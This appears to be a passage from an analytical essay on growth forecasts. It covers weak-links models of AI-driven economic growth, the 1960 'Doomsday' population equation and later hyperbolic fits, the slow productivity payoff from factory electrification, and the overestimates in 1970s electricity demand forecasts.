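The main reply to these models is that the economy may depend on tasks that machines do badly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones made an early version of this argument, that growth is limited by what is essential but hard to improve. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) repeats Charles Jones's favourite illustration, the space shuttle Challenger, which a faulty rubber seal destroyed in 1986, however well its other parts had worked.

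Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn the idea into numbers. The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can replace another. If σ is one half, a 1% fall in the relative price of a task leads people to use only 0.5% more of it, relative to other tasks. Output then follows a simple formula:

1/Y = s/X + (1 − s)/Z

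X is the output of the automated tasks, s is their present share of GDP and Z is the output of everything else. X, Z and total output Y all start at 1. If X becomes infinite, the first term disappears and Y rises to 1/(1 − s). Software is about 2% of GDP, so an infinite supply of everything it does would multiply total output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. For other values of σ below 1, the multiple is 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ).

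The table shows how many times larger the economy becomes when machines do the given share without limit. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. GATE's default is equivalent to about 0.6 but applies only to labour tasks, so the last column is a rough guide to that model.

| Share of GDP automated without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| 33% (half of all labour income) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
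| 70% | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 100 |
| 100% | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

The elasticity matters a great deal near the bottom of the table and very little at the top. The growth rate depends on how quickly the economy moves down the rows, not on the elasticity alone. With the elasticity GATE uses, unlimited output from 30% of tasks makes the economy 1.7 times as large. If that happened over three years, growth would average 20% a year. If it took thirty years, it would add less than two percentage points a year to growth.

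The formula assumes that nothing else changes, so it underestimates the gain from a large shock. If machines did all office work, many office workers would look for jobs in care, construction and other remaining work. With σ at one half, automating a third of GDP multiplies output by 1.5. If the displaced workers also raised the output of the remaining tasks by 40%, the economy would be 2.1 times as large.

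Jones and Tonetti support their argument with the history of automation. They estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, yet growth stayed close to 2% a year. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87% of the TFP growth that followed.

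Jones and Tonetti based these estimates on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which they used to find out which tasks businesses automated and when, a step they call "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half the rate in ChatGPT's answers, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The history is good evidence that extensive automation can coexist with steady growth, but it does not establish how fast machines improved.

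They then simulate two futures with a model in which machines help with research as well as production. In the first, machines keep improving at the rate estimated for American business as a whole. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Past rate of business as a whole | Rate of the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement, compared with people's | 3.6 points faster | 9.5 points faster |
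| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2030 | Just over 2% | 6.1% |
| Growth in 2040 | Just over 2% | 9.6% |
| Income in 2040, compared with the old trend | A few percent higher | 2.4 times as high |

At the historical rate, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, when income per person is about 13% above trend. (The paper's text dates that gain to 2060, which does not fit the growth rates it reports.) At the computer industry's rate, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If 5% of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.

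So the best-known sceptical model also allows explosive growth. However, its fast case has growth above 4% from the start, while the American economy grew at an annual rate of 1.75% in the first half of 2026, according to Haver Analytics' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the computer industry's rate of improvement does spread to the rest of the economy, it will do so later than in the simulation.

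*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects that the model contains nothing specific to AI and that its parts would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. People who expect explosive growth think AI will automate work much faster than earlier machines did, and a model fitted to automation since 1950 largely assumes that it won't. This is a fair criticism of the slow case. It also has some force against the fast case, because both cases use the same historical pattern for how much harder each further task is to automate, whereas AI might learn to do many kinds of work at about the same time. But the objection doesn't affect the weak-links formula, which holds however fast AI arrives, so optimists still have to explain how the last third of the economy gets automated.

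### The assumptions behind double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas agree that explosive growth is possible in theory, and show that a textbook Solow model with innocent-looking settings produces it. They are very optimistic about the technology and think an explosion in AI's abilities has already begun. But they argue that double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years requires five things at once: fast automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on the goods that AI makes cheap, enough buyers and investment, no cyber incidents that destroy economic value, and explosive technical progress from automated research.

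Automation is not yet as fast as these models require for explosive growth. Nick Bloom and co-authors surveyed 6,000 executives (Princeton, 2026). About 70% of their firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and AI had barely affected employment or productivity in the previous three years. They expected it to double productivity growth over the next three years, which would be remarkable by historical standards but would leave growth far below 10%. The survey is from early 2026, so it is weak evidence about the agents that have appeared since. Even so, adoption would have to speed up greatly, because AI still helps with only a small percentage of all work.

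Past experience also suggests that spending on whatever AI makes cheap will not stay high. If σ is one half and the relative price of a service falls by 75%, people use twice as much of it but spend half as much. As its share of spending shrinks, further improvements add less to GDP. Jones points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet growth stayed near 2%, and software is still only about 2% of GDP. Computers did a limited range of tasks, though. An AI that kept taking over new and expensive tasks could maintain its share of spending even as each task became cheap.

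Firms could run short of buyers if AI replaced workers faster than those workers found new jobs. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* discusses Martin Ford's argument, from his book *The Lights in the Tunnel*, that the people who lose their wages to automation also buy the products. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why firms might automate anyway. Suppose ten firms compete, and one of them saves $100 by replacing a worker who used to spend $60 across all ten. That firm loses only $6 in sales, while its rivals lose the other $54. Every firm has the same incentive, so together they may automate more than is good even for their owners.

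This could happen during a rapid transition, but it isn't a general limit on growth. Money that firms no longer pay in wages goes to their owners or to customers through lower prices, and demand falls only if those people neither spend nor invest it. So far there is little sign of a collapse in demand. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that employers cited AI for about a fifth of announced American job cuts in the first nine months of 2026, but consumer spending rose at a 1.8% rate in the first half of the year.

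Investment looks like the more serious constraint. When machines replace workers, growth is sB − δ, so it depends directly on how much people save. In economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde's model, automation produces growth of 11.7% or 2.2% a year depending on how saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026). Households that live hand to mouth lose heavily because they have few savings to buy a share of the machines.

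Cyber incidents seem the least likely of the five obstacles to decide the outcome. American GDP is roughly $34 trillion, so incidents would have to prevent more than $3 trillion of production to cancel ten percentage points of growth, and even more the following year. A single disaster would lower output once, after which growth could resume. Incidents could do more harm indirectly, if they made firms and regulators reluctant to let AI run important systems.

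The remaining assumption is that AI automates research. Current estimates put the feedback within AI research close to the threshold, so it could fall on either side. In most other fields, AI can propose ideas faster than people can test them by building prototypes, running clinical trials or growing crops. Moll and Imas are right that growth needs a research loop to keep accelerating, but a few years of double-digit growth do not require one. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, firms automate existing work so quickly that growth reaches about 15% by 2030, even though faster research contributes almost nothing. Such growth would end once firms had automated all they could.

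A list of five conditions can also make an outcome seem less likely than it is. If each condition had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be only 17%. But they are not independent, because an AI that could handle messy jobs and physical work would satisfy much of the first two conditions and make investment more attractive.

### The bet, and what would settle the argument

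Moll has bet money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms, agreed on X in mid-August. Moll and Andrew Ho will pay William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen a total of $240,000 if American GDP per person grows by 15% in a year by the end of 2033. Otherwise, the three will pay them $60,000. Imas is not a party to the bet. The sums rise with inflation, and only humans count as people, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population.

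The three who took the optimistic side presumably thought the chance was higher than the 20% implied by the odds, especially since they would win in a world where almost everyone was much richer and an extra $100,000 mattered less.

The bet's threshold is so high that the result won't settle the wider dispute. In Jones and Tonetti's fast case, income per person grows by about 7% in 2033, more than three times the usual rate, and Moll and Ho would still win easily. They would also win if growth reached 12%, even though growth that fast would contradict the essay's main claim. Even in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth is almost exactly at the threshold after allowing for population growth.

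Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups disagree because of beliefs they held before they considered AI. Better models alone won't settle the disagreement, since Moll and Imas already expect AI's abilities to explode. A few more years of 2% growth won't settle it either, because the optimists can attribute that to slow adoption. In Jones and Tonetti's slow case, the futures with and without full automation look the same for about 75 years.

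Capital's share of income is more informative. In the explosive models, it rises towards 100% as machines take over the last tasks. If weak links limit growth, spending shifts to whatever people still do, and capital's share stays roughly stable or falls. Jones and Tonetti put it at 35% in 1950, 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. The recent rise fits the explosive models slightly better, but it began before generative AI and may have other causes, such as less competition between firms.

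The clearest test is how fast the economy grows once AI does a large share of the work. Even with its added constraints on growth, GATE projects 12% annual growth when AI can do 40% of tasks. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity, unlimited output from 40% of the economy raises GDP by a total of about 25%. Spread over ten years, that would add a little over two percentage points a year and bring annual growth to between 4% and 5%. If AI were doing 40% of all work and growth were still in that range, GATE would have underestimated how strongly the remaining tasks hold the economy back.

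## The 1960 forecast of infinite population in November 2026

In the explosive models of the last section, higher output pays for more research, which raises output again. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), written at the University of Illinois, described a similar loop for human population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. That day has passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive.

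### How they got the date

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers follow a logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues thought people were different because they can communicate. A larger population can cooperate in more ways, which protects its members from hazards and improves their living conditions. They therefore assumed that the growth rate rises with population:

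growth rate = a N^(1/k)

N is the population, and a and k are constants. This is the hyperbolic equation from the first section with e = 1/k. Its solution is N = K / t^k, where K is another constant and t is the number of years left until N becomes infinite.

To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ almost to the present, leaving out any that seemed to be copied from one another. The best fit was:

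N = 1.79 × 10^11 / t^0.99

Here t counts down to the year 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The data typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

Because k is close to 1, the growth rate is almost proportional to population, and each doubling takes about half the remaining time. In 1960, with 67 years left, the next doubling would take 34 years and the one after that 17. By the end of 2025 the population would be doubling every six months, as Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*.

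The three also wrote that, with their equation and the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They did not publish the calculations. Even if the figures are right, they show only that the estimated date became more stable as data accumulated. A backtest would have compared the forecast from each ruler's time with the population that followed.

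### The formula's record

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, which Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* lists by year. Each growth rate is the average annual rate over the ten years up to that date.

| Year | Formula, billion | Actual, billion | Formula's error | Growth, formula | Growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | −7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | −11% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
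| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | −11% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | −6% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | +12% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | +55% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | +237% | 9.3% | 1.2% |

For more than thirty years the formula's estimates were too low. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The formula's estimate overtook the actual population in about 1995. Fifteen years later it was 55% too high, and by 2020 it was more than three times the actual number.

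The growth rate departed from the forecast much earlier than the total did. It peaked at 2.1% in 1968, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), and then fell, while the formula required it to keep rising. The total stayed close to the curve because population had grown faster than the formula predicted in the 1950s and 1960s, and the slower growth that followed did not erase that lead until the 1990s. This probably explains why writers disagree about when the forecast failed. The historian Alan MacEachern, quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), says its accuracy began to falter around 1993, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the divergence to the late 1970s.

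The 7% fitting error measured how well the curve matched past data, from a period when the growth rate had been rising, so it could not show whether that trend would change. Even after the change began, a growth rate 0.7 percentage points below the curve's would have taken ten years to put the population 7% below the curve, which is no more than the usual scatter in the data.

The margin of 5.5 years covered uncertainty about the equation's constants, but not the possibility that the equation would stop holding. Even if the end date moves to the latest year in that range, the formula gives about 15 billion people for 2020, nearly twice the true figure.

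Von Foerster and colleagues considered the extrapolation modest because it reached only 4% beyond the two millennia covered by the data, but over that short period it took the population from 3 billion to infinity.

They could also have calculated the latest date by which the formula had to fail. Even a country where women have eight children each grows by only about 4% a year, leaving migration aside. The formula reaches that rate in about 2002, when it still gives a believable population of 7.5 billion, and after that it requires people to multiply faster than they can.

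### Why growth slowed

The world's fertility rate was about 5.3 births per woman in 1963, 3.3 in 1990 and 2.2 in 2026, according to Statistics Times. A rate of about 2.1 keeps a population stable in the long run. The world's population is still growing because people live longer and because the large generations born earlier are now having children.

In the equation, every improvement in living conditions meant more people, which was roughly right for most of history. Roodman writes that better ways of growing wheat or raising sheep ultimately led to larger populations, with little change in the standard of living. Over the last century or so, people in most of the world have had fewer children as they grew richer, and the gains have raised incomes instead.

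Higher incomes can't be the whole explanation. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick find that most of the fall in fertility has been outside rich countries and among women with less money and schooling. They say none of the usual explanations accounts for this. They also think global fertility has probably dropped below replacement level. If so, the United Nations' projection that population will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, reported in IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, may be too high.

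### A joke with a serious purpose

The forecast date, November 13, was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the exact day was a joke, and that the error range in the paper's small print is too wide to support an exact day. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman suspects that von Foerster and his colleagues chose the date informally and then fitted the other constants around it.

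Von Foerster and his co-authors didn't expect infinitely many people. The paper's subtitle makes the forecast conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia, and in 1962 they published a follow-up in *Science* on "projections" versus "forecasts". Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the paper with von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to assume an unchanging trend, and to persuade people to act before natural limits ended the growth.

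Von Foerster and his co-authors wanted population control. They were worried about crowding, not the famine that many people feared at the time. They argued that technology had always kept up with the need for food and would do so for at least three more generations, but wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death". They called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. This meant cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or slightly more than two children per family. The proposals they mentioned included new laws and heavy taxes on larger families.

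The world's birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, according to Shendruk. China and some other governments used force to lower their countries' birth rates, but rates also fell in countries that applied no pressure. Cohen criticized von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing smaller families. That is a fair criticism of the equation, though the paper did call for smaller families.

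The exact day and the infinite population can be excused as a joke, but the forecast was wrong well before 2026. The same formula gave 11 billion people for 2010, which was far too high.

### Later fits to population

Researchers with more data got different constants. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* reports values of k from 0.7 to 1. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, estimated that population and the world economy would both reach a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They interpreted the singularity as the start of a different kind of growth and thought the transition might already have begun.

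Their data did not determine the date precisely. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) reports that they got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 with end dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050. A later date can fit the same history if the exponent is larger.

Yakovenko refitted the curve to population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that simple hyperbolic growth held only from about 1700 to 2000, a period he connects with fossil fuels, and that the curve for this period reaches infinity in 2030. For the first 7,000 years, growth was roughly exponential, with the population doubling about every 1,900 years. The close fit over all of recorded history therefore came partly from combining periods with different growth patterns.

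He then replaced the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall as steep as the rise. World population is already slightly above that peak and still growing by about 70 million a year. He uses World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's, but the difference is too small to make the forecast correct. His curve matches the data up to 2023 very well, as the 1960 curve matched the data of its time, but it seems likely to fail much sooner.

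*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbola from a more general equation for positive feedback. The hyperbola approximates this equation only while the feedback is weak, so it breaks down near the singularity. This is a good reason not to believe the predicted infinity, but it doesn't explain the slowdown in population growth, because the full equation rises even faster than the hyperbola.

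### Roodman's fit to world output

Roodman applied the same idea to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He estimated that the growth rate rises with output raised to the power 0.55, so when the economy doubles, its growth rate increases by 46%. He also added random shocks, hoping they would make an explosion possible rather than inevitable, but they made almost no difference. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. As in 1960, these figures assume that the equation is right.

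Roodman tested that assumption by fitting the model to the data before each date and simulating what came next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, and since 1990 it has been unusually low compared with them. If the model were right, its errors would not cluster like this. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth departed from the earlier pattern and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than one would expect from history.

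The output curve now looks much as the population curve did in the 1980s. Roodman's simpler version, without random shocks, passes through $500 trillion in 2037 and about $31 quadrillion at the start of 2046. Traced backwards, it gives about $79 trillion for 2019, only 8% above the actual $73.6 trillion. But it implies that output grew by more than 6% that year, whereas actual growth had averaged only 3.7% a year since 2000.

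He interprets the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run, and does not expect infinite output. The economy could grow explosively again, most plausibly through AI, or it could collapse if it uses up natural resources it depends on.

### How much the ancient data can show

Most of the evidence for these curves comes from periods when nobody counted the world's people. Guinnane's *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* finds that, for most countries, the pre-1500 figures in the atlas behind much of this research are little more than guesses. Output figures are even less reliable. Asterisk's *GDP* quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who called one widely used set of estimates for the years before 1820 "as real as the relics peddled around Europe in the Middle Ages".

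The output series also depends on the population series. Roodman's first value, $1.6 billion for 10,000 BCE, is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. Since most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, early output is largely population multiplied by a roughly constant income. A hyperbola that fits both series is therefore only weak confirmation of hyperbolic growth.

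In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel found very little support for a long-standing hyperbolic trend. He accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a single transition explains the data at least as well. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* cautiously takes the other side, calling the past a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

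In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate is proportional to output, but output also reaches infinity in finite time if the growth rate is proportional to any positive power of output. He added that any curve can be said to fit the data if no limits are set on the size and pattern of its errors. But he agreed that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, and that the data may be too poor for sophisticated statistics to add much.

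Even if past growth came in separate episodes, future growth might not be steady. The economist Robin Hanson modelled history as a series of exponential periods, each much faster than the last, and suggested that in the next one the economy might double in days. His forecast is even more speculative than the hyperbola because it relies on so few past transitions.

### Whether AI could restore the loop

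The feedback that von Foerster and colleagues described may have been real even if their curve forecast population poorly. Cold Takes describes a loop in which more ideas lead to more output, then more people, and then more ideas. The loop weakened when higher output stopped producing more people. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that, given this, we should not be surprised that growth has not sped up since 1880. When ideas get harder to find, steady growth needs an exponentially growing population, and growth accelerates only if extra output makes the population grow faster still.

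If a company can spend its income on AI systems that do research, AI could restore the link between income and the number of researchers without anyone having more children. The biological limit on population growth, about 4% a year, would not apply, because copying a program doesn't take the twenty years needed to raise a person.

This argument depends on whether AI can do all of a researcher's job and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Population figures from Roman or medieval times contain no information about the first question and very little about the second. The 2047 date is also a poor guide to when a restored loop would take off, because it is based on how fast human populations grew and made discoveries.

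## Electricity: factories, power demand and nuclear plants

Like world population when people began having fewer children, American electricity demand fell below forecasts in the 1970s, when prices rose and customers used power more carefully. Utilities kept projecting the old growth rate and building to meet it. Engineers in the 1890s, by contrast, were mostly right about what electric motors would do for factories, but the gains did not appear in national statistics until the 1920s.

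### Why factories gained so little at first

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working, and turning the shafts took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. One breakdown could stop a room or the entire factory.

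Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains how electricity replaced this system. Factories probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. Other firms adopted group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines, so that managers could shut down departments they weren't using. This typically cut coal use by 20–25%. But fuel was at most about 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of those costs.

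The large gains came from unit drive, which put a motor on each machine, so a fault stopped only that machine. Managers could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. Removing the overhead shafts and belts made room for cranes and better lighting. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarized reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

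Unit drive spread slowly for several reasons. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's maximum load. Toolmakers had to redesign machines they had built for belts. Few manufacturers would scrap working equipment, so the best opportunities were in new factories. Cheap power from utilities also came late. In 1909, 64% of factories' motor capacity ran on electricity the factories generated, but by 1919, 57% ran on electricity from utilities.

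The table uses Devine's figures for American manufacturing. The last two columns show average annual growth.

| Period | Electric share of drive capacity at end | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1879–1889 | 0.3% | 2.4% | −2.5% |
| 1889–1899 | Under 5% | 1.4% | −1.0% |
| 1899–1909 | Just under 25% | 1.3% | −1.6% |
| 1909–1919 | 53% | 1.1% | −1.9% |
| 1919–1929 | 78% | 5.6% | 4.3% |

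Electric motors' share of factory power grew slightly more in the 1910s than in the 1920s, yet output per hour grew about five times as fast in the 1920s, so buying motors was not enough to speed up productivity growth. Nobody counted how many factories used unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, but Devine infers from engineering textbooks and debates that it became the main form of electric drive only after the First World War. Power capacity per unit of capital, which had barely changed since 1889, also rose by 36% in the 1920s, as one would expect if factories were switching to unit drive.

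The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in 1990, when economists were wondering why computers had not raised productivity. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts his comparison of computers with electricity. By 1900, two decades after the invention of the light bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, so it was too early for a large effect to appear in the productivity figures. David also calculated that growth in motor capacity could statistically account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing total factor productivity in the 1920s. This is a correlation, and firms that bought many motors may also have been reorganizing for other reasons.

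The 1920s boom raised the level of output per hour but did not lastingly raise its growth rate. Output per hour grew by only 2.0% a year from 1929 to 1937 and 1.6% a year from 1937 to 1948. By the end of the 1920s, it was about 50% higher than it would have been at the pre-1919 growth rate, a gain that reflects all causes and not just electrification.

### What engineers promised

Several of the predictions Devine quotes are specific enough to check. In 1891 Louis Bell said that electricity could beat even large steam engines if it carried power from a cheap source some distance away. Factories at Niagara Falls were using it this way within about five years. In 1895 a speaker at an engineers' meeting expected small electric cranes to transform how materials were handled, and by 1912 a writer thought their importance too obvious to need comment.

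Other promises were less accurate about size or timing. Companies selling motors in the 1890s offered savings of 20–60% on coal, but group drive usually saved an amount at the bottom of that range. In 1904 the engineer G. S. Dunn was confident that even very small machines would "soon" have their own motors. He was right about the direction, but a General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many uses in 1926. F. B. Duncan was more cautious at the same 1904 meeting, saying there would be no permanent advance until toolmakers designed machines and motors for each other. A 1928 textbook described built-in motors as only a trend.

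This is a good record, but Devine chose the quotations to explain a change that succeeded, so the record probably leaves out many failed promises. None of the engineers forecast national productivity. Anyone who had extended Crocker's 20–30% gains to all factories would have been disappointed for nearly twenty years. Output per hour in manufacturing rose by 14% from 1899 to 1909 and by 12% in the next decade, and much of that growth had causes other than motors.

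### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call their general explanation for such delays the productivity J-curve. To benefit from a general-purpose technology, firms must also invest in new procedures, training and organization. Statisticians count the labour that goes into this work but mostly don't count the result as output or capital. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms make these investments and too high when the investments start to raise output.

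Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the factory. Measured output per worker falls by 10% that year, even though the firm has a valuable new layout. The next year all 100 work in production and make 120 units. Measured output per worker rises by 33%, but the new layout has raised it by only 20% from its original level. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden investments that accompany computers and software would have made American TFP 15.9% higher in 2017 than the official figure.

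Output per unit of factory capital halved between 1879 and 1919 and then recovered, which looks like a J-curve, but electrification can't have caused the whole fall. Over 40% of it came before 1889, when motors supplied only 0.3% of drive capacity. The J-curve theory is also hard to test before the upturn, when testing it matters most, because a technology that needs hidden investment and one that doesn't do much produce the same weak figures until then. AI's small measured effect on productivity so far is consistent with both. Direct evidence of how much firms are spending on reorganization would help distinguish them.

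Other researchers question whether electricity is a good model. In 2004 Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used patent citations to test whether electricity had the characteristics of a general-purpose technology. They found that electrical patents influenced a narrower range of later inventions than patents in other fields did. But patents don't record how managers rearranged their factories, and Devine finds that most of the benefit came from that rearrangement. Sceptics have also argued that the spread of computers had little in common with electrification. David defended the parallel with further evidence in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*.

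Robin Hanson expects the same delay for AI. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* (GPT here means general-purpose technology), he argues that large economic effects will take decades because firms must reorganize and build complementary capital. He quotes Andrew McAfee, who expects generative AI to work faster because it spreads over the internet and responds to ordinary language. McAfee is right that access is much easier, since nobody has to tear out shafts or wait for a power line. But factories already ran half their machinery on electricity by 1919, and little benefit had appeared in the statistics. Fast access therefore shortens only the first part of the delay. Unlike electric motors, AI could also shorten the rest if it became good enough to help redesign the work.

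### Seven percent a year

Once electricity was everywhere, forecasters came to assume that demand would keep growing at its past rate. American electricity use grew by 8.5% a year in the 1950s and 7.4% in the 1960s, according to Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025). At 7% a year, demand doubles about every ten years, roughly the time it took to plan and build a large power station. The Office of Technology Assessment told Congress in 1984, in *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, that most utilities in the early 1970s had simply extended the trend line without considering prices or economic growth.

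Growth then fell to 2.6% a year between 1973 and 1982. A utility that planned for ten years of 7.1% annual growth and got 2.6% would have overestimated demand in the tenth year by 54%. Utilities cancelled many plants, but capacity still grew faster than demand. The reserve margin, the excess of available capacity over peak demand, rose from 21% in 1973 to 33% in 1982.

Forecasters lowered their projections only gradually. Every year, the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, added up utilities' ten-year forecasts. When economists Charles Nelson and Stephen Peck plotted these totals together, each line started lower and rose less steeply than the last, so they called the pattern the NERC fan. The table shows the annual growth that utilities expected over the following ten years, as given in NREL's *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*.

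| Forecast made in | Expected growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7% |
| 1978 | 5.2% |
| 1979 | 4.7% |
| 1980 | 4.0% |
| 1981 | 3.4% |
| 1982 | 3.0% |
| 1983 | 2.8% |
| 1984 | 2.5% |
| 1985 | 2.2% |
| 1989 | 1.9% |
| 1992 | 2.0% |

The 1977 forecast implied a 74% rise in demand by 1987. Growth of 3% a year, the average for the 1980s, would have raised demand by 34%.

National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts* attributes the errors to slower economic growth and higher electricity prices, which lasted longer or discouraged demand more than utilities had expected. Electricity had been getting cheaper in real terms for twenty years, but its price then rose about 4% a year from 1970 to 1982, or 60% in total.

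The slower economy explains roughly half of the initial slowdown in electricity growth. According to the figures in Devine's paper, American output grew by 3.9% a year in the 1960s and 3.1% in the 1970s. If electricity use had kept growing almost twice as fast as the economy, it would have grown by 5.9% a year in the 1970s, but it grew by only 4.2%. The rest of the slowdown came from electricity use growing more slowly relative to output, which a trend line could not have predicted.

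Utilities eventually overcorrected. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *NERC's Cloudy Crystal Ball* (2004) found that NERC's forecasts from 1983 onwards had been too low. A reader objected that the forecasts assumed average weather, while actual peaks depended on how hot each summer was. That matters for peak demand, but total electricity use also grew faster than forecast, at 2.4% a year in the 1990s instead of about 2%.

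Earlier forecasting errors cost some customers and investors heavily. Electricity demand in the Pacific Northwest had grown by 7% a year for twenty years, and forecasters expected serious shortages by the 1980s, according to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article "Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact" (2026). The Washington Public Power Supply System started building five nuclear plants, finished one, and in 1983 defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

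### Forecasts of all energy use

The same errors affected forecasts of total energy use. *What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared dozens of forecasts of American energy use in 2000 with actual use, which was at the very bottom of the forecast range. The last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo was for 201 exajoules, based on growth of 3.6% a year, but actual use was 103 exajoules.

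More complicated methods did little better. In 1979 the economists Hudson and Jorgenson assumed roughly correct oil and electricity prices for 2000, but their model still forecast energy use of 168 exajoules. It did not allow for how much technology would change in response to the price shocks. A study of utility forecasts from 1972 to 1982 found that econometric models were no more accurate than extending trends or using judgement.

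Some forecasts assumed trends that could not last. In the 1960s Chauncey Starr noticed that the share of energy going into electricity was rising by 2.6% a year, and projected that it would reach 50% by 2000, but it reached only 33%. If his trend had continued, electricity would have required all of the country's energy by about 2027. The California Energy Commission avoided this mistake in the 1970s by looking at what people used electricity for. It counted air conditioners and found that nearly every home in the Sacramento valley already had one, so it correctly expected growth in demand to slow, as it does when a logistic curve nears its ceiling.

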